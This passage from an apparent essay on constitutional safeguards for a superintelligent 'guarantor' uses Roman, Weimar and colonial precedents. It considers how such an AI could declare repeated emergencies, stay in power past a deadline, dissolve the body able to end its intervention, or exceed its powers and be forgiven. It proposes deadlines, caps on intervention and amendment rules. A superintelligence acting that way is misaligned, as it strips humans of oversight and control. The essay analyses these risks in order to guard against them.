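*Automatic return of control* would have prevented some of what happened in Cyprus. Rost's example is the Roman dictator, to whom the republic gave very wide powers in an emergency. A dictator served for at most six months and had to preserve the constitution rather than change it. Cincinnatus reportedly resolved a military crisis in 458 BC and resigned after sixteen days. But Romans could shame or punish a dictator who stayed too long, and the custom failed when generals had armies loyal to them personally, with Julius Caesar becoming dictator for life in 44 BC.

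A deadline can't force a superintelligence to leave, but it's much easier to tell whether a deadline has passed than whether an emergency is over. The clause should also limit the total time of intervention, because a superintelligence with only a 30-day limit could declare a new emergency every month. For instance, the clause might allow no more than 90 days in any ten years without fresh human consent.

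Germany's Weimar constitution shows how a power to end an emergency can fail. The president could rule by decree, but parliament could cancel any decree. When parliament did so in July 1930, the president dissolved it and issued the decree again. An exception clause should therefore forbid the guarantor to suspend, dissolve or replace the body that can end its intervention. If members of that body are organising the massacre that prompted the intervention, the power to end it should pass to a court or to humans from other domains, not to the guarantor.

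### Changing the clause

The drafters will make mistakes, so somebody must be able to amend the clause. The *Treaty of Guarantee* has five short articles and no procedure for amending or ending it. Under Neyman's proposal, the major powers could amend the night-watchman's duties or retire it entirely. Neyman thinks the text shouldn't name the United States and China, because they may not matter much in a hundred years. For the same reason, a treaty that still gave the Vatican its former importance would look strange today.

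A high bar protects the domain from sudden changes, but also protects whoever benefits from the existing terms. One reader noted that when countries negotiate their way out of the night-watchman's rule, their bargaining would depend on what would happen if the talks failed. At present the last resort is war. If the guarantor has ruled out war, failed talks would probably leave the terms unchanged, so those who like the arrangement can wait.

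Residents might also vote for too much intervention. Rost expects legislatures to hand over one task after another to a superintelligence that has done well so far. Each transfer could be democratic, but together they could leave the legislature with nothing to do. A crisis could do the same faster, if the guarantor exceeded its powers, saved many lives and was forgiven afterwards. In these cases the residents themselves would remove the guarantor's restraint, whereas a guardian devoted to welfare might abandon it through its own calculations. Rost proposes terms that are hard to change, emergency procedures agreed in advance, and an independent body to decide where the guarantor's powers end.

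Narrowing an exception and widening it call for different rules. If the exception concerns only internal harm, residents could be free to narrow it by an ordinary vote, while widening it would take two large majorities several years apart. Minorities would need a veto over any change that removed their own protection, since otherwise a government planning a massacre could first repeal the clause against it. Changing an exception that protects outsiders, like the ban on a rival superintelligence, also needs the outsiders' agreement. Every version should be public, because residents who don't know the current terms can't tell whether their guarantor is keeping them. In Awadh, the king and the East India Company's own officials did not know for years that the treaty of 1837 was void.
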